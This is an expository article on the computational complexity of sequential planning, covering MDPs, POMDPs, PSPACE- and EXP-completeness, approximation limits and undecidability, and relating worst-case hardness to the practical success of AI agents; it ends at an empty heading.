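# Worst-Case Hardness of Planning and the Practical Success of AI Agents

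## Sequential planning and what a worst-case result says

Sequential planning means choosing a series of actions in which each action changes what the later ones can achieve. A delivery robot, a chess program and a software agent working through a long coding task all have to do it. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, places general forms of planning in classes of problems that theorists know or strongly suspect have no efficient solution method. For some forms, no algorithm can answer every case correctly, however long it runs.

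Worst-case hardness has not stopped programs from planning. Garey and Johnson's 1979 textbook on hard problems included a cartoon of an employee who cannot find a fast method and tells his boss that a crowd of famous computer scientists could not find one either. The moral was to give up. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, argues that this moral no longer holds, because good tools now solve many practical cases of those problems, or come close, and a proof of hardness has become a reason to try other approaches. Language-model agents are a newer example. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude model had completed a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days of largely autonomous work, which involved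 a very long series of choices about what to try next.

A hardness theorem applies to an infinite family of problems, so it is compatible with agents succeeding on particular problems in that family. How much this distinction explains depends on the details of the models and theorems.

### A prize behind one of two doors

The standard model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts: a finite set of states of the world, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and the agent always sees the present state. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent gets only signals about the state, which may be noisy, and the model includes the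 probability of each signal.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate hidden states with a game. A prize is behind one of two doors and a tiger is behind the other. The agent earns 10 points for opening the prize's door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the prize is again placed at random.

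The agent's belief is the probability it gives to each possible state, given all it has done and seen. Here one number is enough, the probability that the prize is on the left. It starts at 0.5. A reading of "left" raises it to 0.85. A second reading of "left" raises it to (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15), which is about 0.97, while a reading of "right" instead would return it to 0.5. An agent that knows its current belief gains nothing from remembering anything else about the past.

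If an agent's belief that the prize is behind a door is 0.5, opening that door is worth −45 points on average. At 0.85 it is still worth −6.5, because the penalty for the tiger is much larger than the reward for the prize. At 0.97 it is worth about +6.7. An agent with one action left should therefore open a door only if its belief that the prize is there exceeds 0.9, and should otherwise listen, for a one-point penalty.

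A policy is a rule for choosing an action after each possible history, and the best policy depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which rewards count. With two steps to go, the best policy always starts by listening, however confident the agent is, because opening a door would reset the game and leave the agent ignorant at its last step. When the game has no fixed end, each reward is multiplied by a discount factor, a number below 1, once for every step that has passed, which keeps the total finite. With a factor of 0.9, ten points count as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. For this discounted game, Kaelbling and colleagues found that one best policy is to keep listening until one side is ahead by two readings, then open that door.

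When the sensor's accuracy drops from 85% to 65%, the required lead grows from two readings to five. The description of the game barely changes, but the agent has more to keep track of. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no bound on the size of the best policy that could be computed in advance from the size of the problem. This suggests why hidden states make planning hard.

### Counting the work

When the agent can see the state, planning is a matter of working backwards. Let Vₙ(s) stand for the most reward the agent can expect from state s with n steps to go. With no steps left it is zero, and for larger n

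Vₙ(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₙ₋₁(s′) ],

where R is the reward, γ the discount factor, P the transition probability, and the sum runs over all next states s′. This procedure is value iteration, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. With N states and M actions, each round takes about M × N² multiplications. A thousand states, ten actions and a hundred steps come to a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds.

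Complexity theorists call such a method efficient because its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Here, doubling the number of states multiplies the work of a round by four. If the work grew exponentially, one more item in the input could double it, and thirty more could multiply it by about a billion. For convenience, theorists turn each task into a yes-or-no question, such as whether some policy earns at least K points, and sort these questions into classes.

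| Class | Problems it contains | Do its hardest members lack a polynomial-time algorithm? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | solvable in polynomial time | no |
| NP | a proposed solution takes polynomial time to check | believed, unproved |
| PSPACE | solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, whatever the time | believed, unproved |
| EXP (or EXPTIME) | solvable in exponential time | proved |
| NEXP | a proposed solution takes up to exponential time to check | proved |

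*Computational Complexity*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, uses a jigsaw puzzle to convey the idea of NP. Assembling a large puzzle may take a lot of searching, but anyone can see at a glance whether a finished one is right.

Each class in the table contains the one above it. PSPACE contains NP because a machine can try every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same memory. EXP contains PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many configurations, so if it runs for more steps than that, it must have repeated a configuration and will loop forever.

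The proof that P differs from EXP uses this task: read the text of a program, run the program on its own text for 2ⁿ steps, where n is the text's length, and output the opposite of its answer. This can be done in exponential time but not in polynomial time, because a polynomial-time program for the task, given its own text, would have to output the opposite of its own answer. A short program may need more than 2ⁿ steps to finish, but padding its text with idle lines increases n until 2ⁿ exceeds its running time. Since NEXP contains EXP, P differs from NEXP as well.

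Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the claim that P is strictly smaller than NP as perhaps the most fundamental conjecture in theoretical computer science. P is known to be strictly smaller than EXP, so in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, at least one class must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which.

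AI systems have recently produced claims related to these questions. NDTV reports that an internal Claude model wrote a 70-page proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP and that a proof-checking program accepted it, though by Anthropic's account no human mathematician had checked it. The proof does not settle P versus NP itself. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis holds that hard NP problems take time 2^(εn) or more for some fixed ε above zero (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory*). Outside review was still under way when *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) described the claim. If the refutation survives, estimates of how slow certain problems must be will need revision, but hardness results that assume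 only P ≠ NP will stand. P versus NP remained unsolved at the end of November 2026, according to *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026).

### Reductions and completeness

Theorists use reductions to place a planning problem in this scheme. A reduction efficiently translates every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B yields a fast algorithm for A. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it, which makes it one of the hardest problems in the class.

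How certain a hardness result is depends on the complexity class. Finite-horizon POMDP planning is PSPACE-complete, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm if P differs from PSPACE, which is believed but not proven. Problems complete for EXP or NEXP have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) makes the same distinction between "probably intractable" and "provably intractable" planning problems.

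A completeness result can also show that a problem is tractable. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning in an explicitly listed MDP is complete for P, and therefore solvable in polynomial time. Their result covers finite horizons of a length polynomial in the size of the MDP, and infinite horizons with either discounted rewards or average reward per step. Value iteration solves the finite-horizon case. For discounted rewards, Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, describe the known proof, which translates the problem into a linear program, where a weighted sum is optimised under linear constraints. The program needs one variable for each state and one constraint for each pair of state and action, and linear programs can be solved in polynomial time.

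Because solving MDPs is P-complete, parallel machines are unlikely to speed it up dramatically. If many processors could solve every MDP very fast, they could do the same for every problem in P, and few theorists expect that. The difficulty comes from chance, since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that parallel machines can solve the problem very fast when every action has only one possible outcome.

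### The conditions inside a hardness theorem

Worst-case hardness is the claim that no efficient algorithm solves every instance of a problem as instances grow. The claim can fail if any of these conditions changes, for example if an algorithm only has to solve some instances or the instances are bounded in size.

The theorem covers every instance, so a method counts as slow if even one strange family of inputs makes it slow. Such a method can still work well in practice. In 1972 Klee and Minty built linear programs on which a standard version of the simplex method takes exponentially many steps, but the method, the usual tool of practitioners, went on performing well. Littman and colleagues observed in 1995 that the polynomial-time algorithms for linear programming ran so slowly that people rarely used them. Klee and Minty's result concerned only one algorithm, though, and linear programming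 is in P. A hardness theorem is much stronger because it covers every algorithm, including those not yet invented.

One reason theorists prefer the worst case is that an average requires specifying which inputs occur and how often. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes on the subject, worst-case measures often prove more reliable unless one makes fairly specific assumptions. But a worst-case result does not show how hard typical instances are in practice.

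The phrase *as instances grow* matters as much. Any single instance, however large, can be solved by a trivial program that prints the stored answer. The theorem describes how running time grows with instance size, but it does not determine the running time at any particular size. A running time of 1.0001ⁿ is exponential but comes to only about 1.1 steps at n = 1,000, while n¹⁰⁰ is polynomial but comes to an infeasible 10¹⁰⁰ steps at n = 10.

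The theorem is about any single algorithm. It is consistent with a toolkit in which each method handles one kind of instance, as long as there are some instances that none of the methods handles. Such instances must exist, because running a fixed set of methods side by side amounts to running one algorithm. Whether anyone wants to solve those instances is an empirical question that the proof does not address.

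The word *solves* also needs a precise meaning. Many hardness proofs concern finding the exact optimum, while approximate planning asks only for a policy whose value is within a stated error of the optimum. For MDPs, if two successive rounds of value iteration differ by less than ε in every state, the policy that acts greedily on the resulting values loses at most 2εγ/(1−γ) against the optimum. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a difference of 0.01, the loss is at most 0.18. For harder planning problems, a hardness theorem about exact solutions does not establish whether approximate solutions are also hard to find, which needs a separate proof.

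The last condition matters because running time counts as polynomial or exponential relative to the *length of the input*, which depends on how the input is written down. Value iteration needs one round for each step of the horizon. A horizon of a billion steps takes only 30 binary digits, and each further digit doubles the number of rounds. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noticed in 1987 that this made value iteration an exponential-time method, but they did not know whether a faster one existed. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018) that, with the horizon in binary, choosing the best first action in an explicitly listed, fully visible MDP is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists. The same problem is P-complete when the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP.

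Their proof is a reduction. They began with an arbitrary computation that runs for exponential time and encoded the contents of its memory as numbers inside a simple program with counters. They then rewrote that program as one function, built from additions and maximums, applied to its own output H times. Value iteration has the same form, since it repeats a maximum over weighted sums once per step, so they could build an MDP in which the best first action reveals how the original computation ends. Value iteration stores only one number per state, but it may still need a lot of memory, because those numbers can halve at every step and writing them out exactly may take exponentially many digits.

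### Explicit and compact descriptions

The description of the states has a much larger effect than that of the horizon, which is a single number. The polynomial-time results assume an explicit description, in which the input lists every state and gives the transition probabilities in a table of N × N × M entries. People usually give a compact description instead, in which they name variables and specify how each action changes them. The states are then the combinations of values that the variables can take.

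Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use the example of an office robot that fetches coffee, collects mail and tidies a laboratory. Six variables describe its world: five possible locations, five degrees of tidiness, and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether the robot is holding coffee. This gives 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. The robot has seven actions, so the full transition table has 400 × 400 × 7 = 1.12 million entries, while the compact description fills half a page. Adding one more yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of the table.

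Thirty yes-or-no variables make 2³⁰ states, about 1.07 billion, and the transition table for a single action would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. Liberatore (2004) noted that an explicit list of states is always exponential in the number of variables. Each round of value iteration therefore takes work that is polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the number of variables.

A different way of counting explains part of this, but it leaves open whether some method could find a good plan from the compact description without going through the states. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time method can do so on every problem, even in the simplest kind of planning, where each action has only one possible outcome and the agent only has to get from a start to a goal. Finding a path takes polynomial time if the input is the whole graph of states, but deciding whether one exists is PSPACE-complete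 if the input consists of variables and rules for actions, a 1994 result of Bylander's that *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* cites. For some very compact descriptions of MDPs, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* includes cases in which computing the optimal policy provably takes more than polynomial time, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

Compactness also helps a planner. Only a tiny fraction of the transition tables with a billion states can be described in a short text, and those tables have regularities the planner can use. In the office example, delivering coffee has no effect on whether the mail has come. This is clear from the compact description but hard to see in the table of 1.12 million numbers. The survey by Boutilier and colleagues centers on methods that use such regularities to treat large groups of states alike. Those methods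 can fail on instances whose variables all interact, and the hardness proofs use instances of this kind.

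## Planning when the state is hidden

Finite-horizon planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete even when the input lists every state, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*.

The easier half of this result is that polynomial memory is enough to compute the best achievable value, provided the horizon is polynomial in the size of the problem. A program can walk through the tree of possible histories, taking the maximum wherever the agent acts and the average wherever chance does. The tree is exponentially large, but it is only as deep as the horizon, and the program stores only one branch at a time. The harder half is showing that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into a POMDP.

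### One hidden clause

The proof starts from quantified Boolean formulas. These are statements about true-or-false variables, each introduced by "there is" or "for every". Here is one with three variables and two clauses:

There is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ with (x₁ or x₃) and (x₂ or not x₃).

Such a formula describes a game. One player sets x₁, an opponent sets x₂, and the first player sets x₃ after seeing x₂. The formula is true if the first player can always make both clauses true. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

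The reduction turns the game into a POMDP in which a fair coin replaces the opponent. In the first step, the process draws one of the two clauses with equal probability. Each variable then takes two steps. In one, the agent sets the variable's value if the formula introduces it with "there is", and the coin sets it if the formula introduces it with "for every". In the other, the process records whether that value makes the drawn clause true. In the last step, the agent loses one point if none of the values made the clause true. The agent sees the values of the variables but neither the drawn clause nor the record.

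That makes 2n + 2 steps for n variables, or eight here. The printed paper had 2m + 2, where m is the number of clauses, and a one-line *Erratum* corrected it. Under the misprinted formula, this example would stop after six steps, before the agent could lose anything.

If the agent sets x₁ to true and later sets x₃ to false, both clauses hold whatever the coin does, and the agent never loses a point. If it sets x₁ to false, the coin makes x₂ false half the time, and then "x₁ or x₃" needs x₃ to be true while "x₂ or not x₃" needs it to be false. Whichever value the agent picks, there is an even chance that the process is checking the clause that value makes false, so the agent's expected loss is at least 1/4. An agent that could see the drawn clause would choose x₃ to satisfy it and never lose. Because the clause is hidden, the agent can be sure of losing nothing only if its choices make every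 clause true at once, which is what the truth of the formula requires.

In this example the right value of x₃ does not depend on the coin. If the clauses were "x₂ or x₃" and "not x₂ or not x₃", the agent would have to set x₃ to the opposite of x₂. In a longer formula the right reply can depend on every earlier toss, and twenty tosses have about a million possible outcomes. The POMDP stays small, with a few dozen states in the example and a number proportional to n × m in general, but the policy may need a separate reply for each sequence of tosses. Nobody knows how to write every such policy briefly enough to check it in polynomial time, so the problem probably lies outside NP.

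If the agent gets no signals, a policy is just a list of actions, one for each step, and a proposed list is quick to check. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this version of the planning problem is NP-complete. An agent that gets no signals can never earn more reward than an agent that gets some, but its planning problem is in a lower complexity class.

### Unlimited preparation

A policy that takes a long time to compute might still be quick to run. A manufacturer could spend years of computing time on one robot's task and then install a small, fast program. This works for explicitly listed MDPs, where the program needs at most a table with one action for each state and step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis asked whether it also works for POMDPs, allowing any amount of precomputation as long as the installed program uses only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

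They concluded that some POMDPs most likely have no short, fast program that plays optimally. Suppose every POMDP had one. To decide whether a quantified formula is true, one could then build its POMDP and ask whether some short program always makes the drawn clause true, whichever clause is drawn and however the tosses land. A single quick run is enough to check a given program on a given clause and sequence of tosses. Questions of the form "is there a short x such that every short y passes a quick test?" make up a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and lies inside PSPACE. PSPACE would therefore equal Σ₂ᵖ, which is thought unlikely.

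The result assumes that PSPACE differs from Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists believe but have not proved. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ PSPACE, because if P equalled PSPACE, Σ₂ᵖ, which lies between them, would equal PSPACE too. The result covers any neural network that does a fixed amount of computation at each step, however long its training took. If the assumption holds, there are families of POMDPs for which no polynomial-size network plays optimally. The argument applies only to optimal play and does not limit how close to optimal a small program can get.

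### Policies with little memory

One response to the PSPACE result is to search only among simple policies. The simplest are memoryless policies, which choose an action based only on the latest signal. There are far fewer of them, and each takes little space to write down, but finding the best one is still NP-hard.

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) sketches the proof, which goes back to Littman in 1994. The proof uses formulas without "for every", where the question is only whether some assignment makes all the clauses true. The agent goes through the clauses one variable at a time, sees only the name of the current variable, and answers "true" or "false". If the answer makes the clause true, the agent moves to the next clause. Otherwise it moves to the next variable in the same clause, and if none is left,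 the walk ends with no reward. The agent earns one point if it gets through the last clause.

An agent that remembered its path would find this easy. Nothing in the process is random, so the agent would always know which clause it was in, and could answer "true" to x₃ in one clause and "false" in another. A memoryless agent has to give the same answer every time x₃ comes up. It can earn the point only if some assignment makes the whole formula true, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The restriction on memory creates the hardness in this example.

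Adding a little memory to a policy does not change the complexity class, because a policy with a fixed number of memory states is a memoryless policy for a larger POMDP, whose states are pairs of an original state and a memory state. For some problems, a little memory is enough. Lusena and colleagues mention a maze, due to McCallum, that an agent can play optimally with one bit. But *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that even deciding whether policies with a constant amount of memory can reach a goal with probability arbitrarily close to 1 is NP-complete.

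Letting the agent randomise can improve a simple policy but make the best one harder to find. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, studied an agent that sees and remembers nothing. Finding the best fixed probabilities for choosing its actions is NP-hard, whereas a planner can find the best single action to repeat forever by trying each one in turn.

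The proof uses a network in which each point has three neighbours. Each action moves the agent to a chosen point, and the agent is penalized if that point is its current one or a neighbour of it. For example, take six points in two groups of three, with each point linked to all three points in the other group. If the agent chooses among all six points with equal probability, the chance of a penalty on each move is 4/6, since moving to the current point or any of its three neighbours is penalized. If it chooses only among the three points of one group, the chance is 1/3. In general, the best policy chooses with equal probability among a largest set of points in which no two are neighbours, and finding the size of such a set is a classic NP-hard problem.

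Nobody has shown that this problem belongs to NP. The best action probabilities may involve square roots, so a planner cannot always write them down exactly and check them. Vlassis and colleagues proved that the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots is at most a given whole number, a question whose complexity has been open since the 1970s. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) shows that, when the aim is to reach a goal with at least a given probability, finding a randomised policy with a fixed amount of memory is exactly as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables has a real root. That puts it somewhere between NP and PSPACE.

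A looser restriction allows any policy with a short description, even if its actions depend on the whole history. Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) shows that just computing the expected reward of such a policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE that covers questions such as whether more than half of all coin sequences lead to success. Finding the best such policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing a solution and checking it with a PP solver. This is believed to be easier than PSPACE but is still far from polynomial time.

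### Settling for less than the best

The other way to lower the standard is to accept a policy that is good but not optimal. The 1987 proof leaves open whether this is easier, because the agent's best chance of winning can be almost the same for true and false formulas. When a formula is false, the agent may lose only if the process draws one particular clause and the coin tosses produce one particular sequence. With 100 clauses and 20 tosses, that happens about once in 100 million plays. The proof therefore shows that it is hard to distinguish a policy that never loses from one that loses that rarely, but a planner does not need to do this if losing 1% of the time is acceptable.

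Proving that planning is hard at an exponentially small error is a weaker result than proving it is hard at a constant error. A method that gets within one part in 100 million of the best value also gets within 1%, so if the 1% task is hard, the finer one is too, but the finer task can be hard when the 1% task is not. To rule out useful approximations, a proof that encodes a formula as a planning problem has to leave a large gap between the best value when the formula is true and when it is false.

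Lusena and colleagues constructed such gaps. They mainly measure error relative to the best value. With non-negative rewards and an error ε between 0 and 1, the policy must earn at least (1 − ε) times the best value, so at ε = 0.9 a tenth of the best value is enough.

| Problem and kind of policy | Error allowed | What a polynomial-time method would imply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| POMDP, memoryless | any constant ε below 1 | P = NP |
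| POMDP, memoryless | anything at least as good as the average memoryless policy | P = NP |
| POMDP, action depends on the latest signal and the step number | any constant ε below 1 | P = NP |
| POMDP, action depends on the full history (value only) | any constant ε below 1 | P = PSPACE |
| Compactly described MDP with visible state, memoryless | any constant number of points | P = EXP, which is false |

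For memoryless policies, changing the rewards creates the gap. In the walk through the clauses, let failure give a reward of 1 and success a reward of 2/(1 − ε), rounded up, which is 20 when ε = 0.9. If the formula has a satisfying assignment, a method that guarantees a tenth of the best value must find a policy worth at least 2. Only policies that encode a satisfying assignment are worth more than 1, so the method would solve an NP-complete problem.

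Policies that may also use the step number need a different construction, because a step counter would let the agent answer inconsistently in the walk. Lusena and colleagues instead had the process secretly draw one of m clauses, as in the 1987 proof, while the agent sets the variables in a fixed order with no signals. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the agent still passes with probability up to 1 − 1/m. They then chained m² copies of the test and gave a reward only for passing all of them. With ten clauses, an agent that passes each test with probability 0.9 passes all 100 with probability of about 0.00003, whereas an agent using a satisfying assignment always passes them all.

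Chaining a polynomial number of copies does not work for full-history policies, since the chance of failing one copy may be exponentially small. Lusena and colleagues instead used Shamir's 1992 proof that IP = PSPACE. It implies that any PSPACE problem can be translated into a game against a coin that the player wins either almost always or almost never. This supplies the constant gap, but a POMDP with polynomially many states cannot store all the values chosen during the game. The process therefore secretly stores the value of one randomly chosen variable. After the game, the agent must recite its values clause by clause, and if one contradicts the stored value, the agent gets no reward in that round or any later one.

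An agent can still gain by lying for a while, because the stored variable is often not the one it lies about, but over many rounds this gain matters little. With n variables and k rounds, the agent can collect at most k/2ᶜ + 2n in a game it should lose and more than k(1 − 1/2ᶜ) in a winnable one, where a larger constant c makes the outcome of the game more certain. With n = 10, c = 4 and k = 1,000, it can collect at most 82.5 in the first case and more than 937.5 in the second. Even a method that might report only a tenth of the true value would tell the two games apart, since a tenth of 937.5 is still more than 82.5.

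The theorem concerns the *value* of the best policy because the policy itself may be too long to write out. With two possible signals and 30 steps, a full table listing an action for every possible history of signals has about 2.1 billion entries.

The result on compactly described MDPs is weaker than its place in the table suggests. It needs no unproved assumption, but it allows an error of only a constant number of points in problems whose rewards are too large to write out in polynomial space. Multiplying all rewards by a million leaves the best policy unchanged but makes a one-point error a million times smaller relative to the optimum, so when rewards have no limit, allowing only a constant error can be extremely strict. The relative gap in this proof is far smaller than in the 1987 proof, so the theorem rules out methods that can quickly reach any desired precision, but not a fast method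 that always earns, say, half of the optimum.

An additive error means something different when rewards have a fixed ceiling. Lusena and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko for problems where the aim is to reach a goal and only a bounded number of states share each signal. In these problems, a planner can get within any constant of the best probability of success in polynomial time. This is consistent with the theorems in the table. If the process has no fixed end, however, even approximation can be impossible for any algorithm.

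Lusena and colleagues advised developers not to look for one general POMDP method that guarantees both speed and quality. They added that existing algorithms would be both fast and close to optimal on many instances, and suggested that experiments might be the best way to judge an approximation method in reasonable time.

### A view of the next two steps

Planning can also be hard when the agent has extra information. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead*, Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026) studied explicitly listed MDPs in which the agent sees the current state and, before acting, the random outcomes of every possible sequence of its next ℓ actions. A driver whose navigation app reports live traffic on each possible route has similar information. For both discounted and average reward, optimal planning takes polynomial time when ℓ = 1 but is NP-hard when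 ℓ ≥ 2.

With one step of look-ahead, the agent sees which next state each action would lead to and takes the best action. The planner has to average over everything the agent might see, and with ten states and five actions there are 10⁵ = 100,000 possible combinations of next states. Pla and colleagues avoided listing them by ranking the 50 pairs of action and next state by value and computing, for each pair, the probability that it appears and no higher-ranked pair does. A linear program built on this calculation finds the optimal policy.

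The same shortcut fails with two steps. In the hard instances, the agent first sees a random set of k options and can either commit to choosing from that set or wait for a new one. Each option has a random payoff, which the agent sees only after committing. It then takes the option with the largest payoff, so a set is worth the expected maximum of its payoffs. To decide whether to wait, the agent must know how good the best possible set of k options is, and finding that set is NP-hard.

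The extra view never leaves the agent worse off, since the agent could ignore it and plan in polynomial time as before, but making the best use of it becomes hard. Losing information can raise the complexity just as abruptly. Pla and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Walsh and others that planning is NP-hard in general when the agent observes the state only after a constant delay.

The look-ahead theorem concerns exact optimality, and Pla and colleagues leave open whether good approximations are also hard to find. Their proof requires dense, irregular transitions and a discount factor close to 1, so that delayed rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. They note that the proof fails when the discount factor is below one half, and they suspect that the problem may become tractable there.

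## Planning with no fixed end

The PSPACE result for hidden states assumes a fixed horizon, so there are finitely many policies and a planner with enough time could try them all. Many tasks have no such limit, for example when a robot may search a building for as long as it takes. For such tasks, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. This means that no algorithm answers the question correctly on all inputs, however much time and memory it uses.

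### A plan as a string of symbols

Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which Michael Rabin introduced in 1963. Such an automaton has finitely many states and reads a string of symbols from left to right. Each symbol determines the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Some states are accepting, and the probability that the automaton accepts a string is the probability that it is in one of them after the last symbol. The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any string with probability above a threshold, such as 1/2.

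An agent that gets no signals faces the same question. Suppose a blind robot has to put exactly three scoops of flour into a bowl, and each attempt adds a scoop with probability 0.8. The states are the possible numbers of scoops, plus one state for "too many". Three attempts succeed with probability 0.512, so a plan with a better than even chance exists. If the recipe needs four scoops, the best plans are four or five attempts, which each succeed with probability of only about 0.41, so no plan has a better than even chance.

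This case is easy because the robot has only one action, and after a certain number of attempts its chances only fall. With several actions, a plan for a blind agent is a string whose symbols are actions, and there are infinitely many such strings. An algorithm that decided whether a good enough plan exists would solve the emptiness problem, which is undecidable. Planning is also undecidable when the agent gets signals, because the general problem includes the case in which the signal is always the same.

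Madani and colleagues extended the result to infinite-horizon POMDPs whose policies are scored by total reward with or without discounting, by average reward per step, or by the avoidance of bad states. In the undiscounted planning problem, a planner can go through strings of actions in order of length and compute each one's probability of success, so it will eventually find a good enough plan if there is one. If there is none, as Boutilier and colleagues point out, the search may never stop.

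### A computer hidden in coin tosses

Nasu and Honda first proved in 1969 that the emptiness problem is undecidable. Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, explains a different proof, which Condon and Lipton sketched in 1989. The proof uses a simple machine with a fixed program and two counters. At each step, the machine can test whether a counter is zero and add or subtract one. Such machines can simulate any computer, and no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it will halt when both counters start at zero.

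The string in this proof records the machine's run, giving both counters after every step. A count of five appears as a block of five identical symbols. An automaton can check that the record starts at zero, follows the program and ends with the machine halting. It cannot directly check that two blocks have the same length, because it has fixed memory and the blocks can be arbitrarily long. It uses coin tosses instead.

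Suppose the automaton reads i copies of the letter a and then j copies of b. It tosses a red coin twice for every a, an orange coin twice for every b, and a blue and a green coin once each for every letter. It then checks which coins came up heads every time. If i = j, it tosses each coin 2i times, so the chance that red or orange comes up all heads equals the chance that blue or green does.

If i is 10 and j is 22, the red coin gets 20 tosses and comes up heads every time with probability 2⁻²⁰. The blue and green coins get 32 tosses each, so the probability that either comes up heads every time is at most 2⁻³¹. Red and orange are therefore about 2,000 times as likely to win, and a win by either is evidence that the lengths differ. The automaton also tracks the difference between i and j modulo 12, which detects any difference that is not a multiple of 12. Any other nonzero difference is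 at least 12, so the factor is at least 2¹¹.

Most of these comparisons are inconclusive. The automaton marks a record correct only if every comparison in it favours equality, and incorrect only if all of them favour a difference. It accepts the string as soon as it marks one record correct, and rejects it once it has marked ten incorrect. If the machine halts, a string that repeats the true record often enough passes with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, there is no true record, and the automaton accepts every string with probability at most 0.01.

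Approximation does not help. A method that estimated a blind agent's best chance of success to within 0.4 would distinguish 0.99 from 0.01, and so would decide whether the machine halts. Condon and Lipton's construction can bring the two probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 and 0.

Planning can also be undecidable when the problem is small. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (Rote, 2024) constructs one automaton with seven states and at most six symbols for which the problem is undecidable even though only the starting probabilities vary. An algorithm exists for automata with two states. In the seven-state automaton, the probability of acceptance barely exceeds the threshold. A technique by Gimbert and Oualhadj can widen the gap to almost the whole range from 0 to 1 while roughly doubling the number of states, but the transition probabilities then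 vary with the input too.

### What discounting changes

The abstract of the 1999 paper claims that the undecidability results also apply to approximation, and Boutilier and colleagues took this to include near-optimal planning with discounted rewards. The 2003 journal version restricts the claim to undiscounted objectives. *The Complexity of POMDPs with Long-run Average Objectives* (Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto, 2019) notes that approximation is decidable with discounting, because a planner can replace the endless problem with a finite-horizon one.

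Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95. The total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and rewards after step 149 add at most 20 × 0.95¹⁴⁹, or about 0.0096. If an error of 0.01 is acceptable, the planner can solve the 149-step problem and ignore the rest.

This makes the answer computable, but the computation can be very large. With two actions and two signals, there are 4¹⁴⁹ possible histories of 149 steps, or about 5 × 10⁸⁹. If the planner accepts an error of one point, 5% of the maximum, 59 steps are enough, but that still leaves about 3 × 10³⁵ histories. With the original error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.999, the planner has to look 11,508 steps ahead.

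Deciding whether the best discounted value exceeds an exact threshold remains undecidable. To see why, suppose a blind agent feeds symbols to an automaton for no reward until it chooses to stop. It then earns one point if the automaton is in an accepting state and loses one point otherwise. A plan that feeds in n symbols, which the automaton accepts with probability p, is worth 0.95ⁿ × (2p − 1). This is positive exactly when p is above 1/2. Never stopping is worth zero, so deciding whether the best policy is worth more than zero is the same as solving the emptiness problem.

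A string of 1,000 symbols that the automaton accepts with probability 0.99 is worth only about 5 × 10⁻²³ points to this agent. By looking further and further ahead, a planner can determine whether the best value is above or below the threshold whenever the two differ. It runs forever only when they are exactly equal, so the discounted problem is undecidable entirely because of ties.

### Finite memory of unknown size

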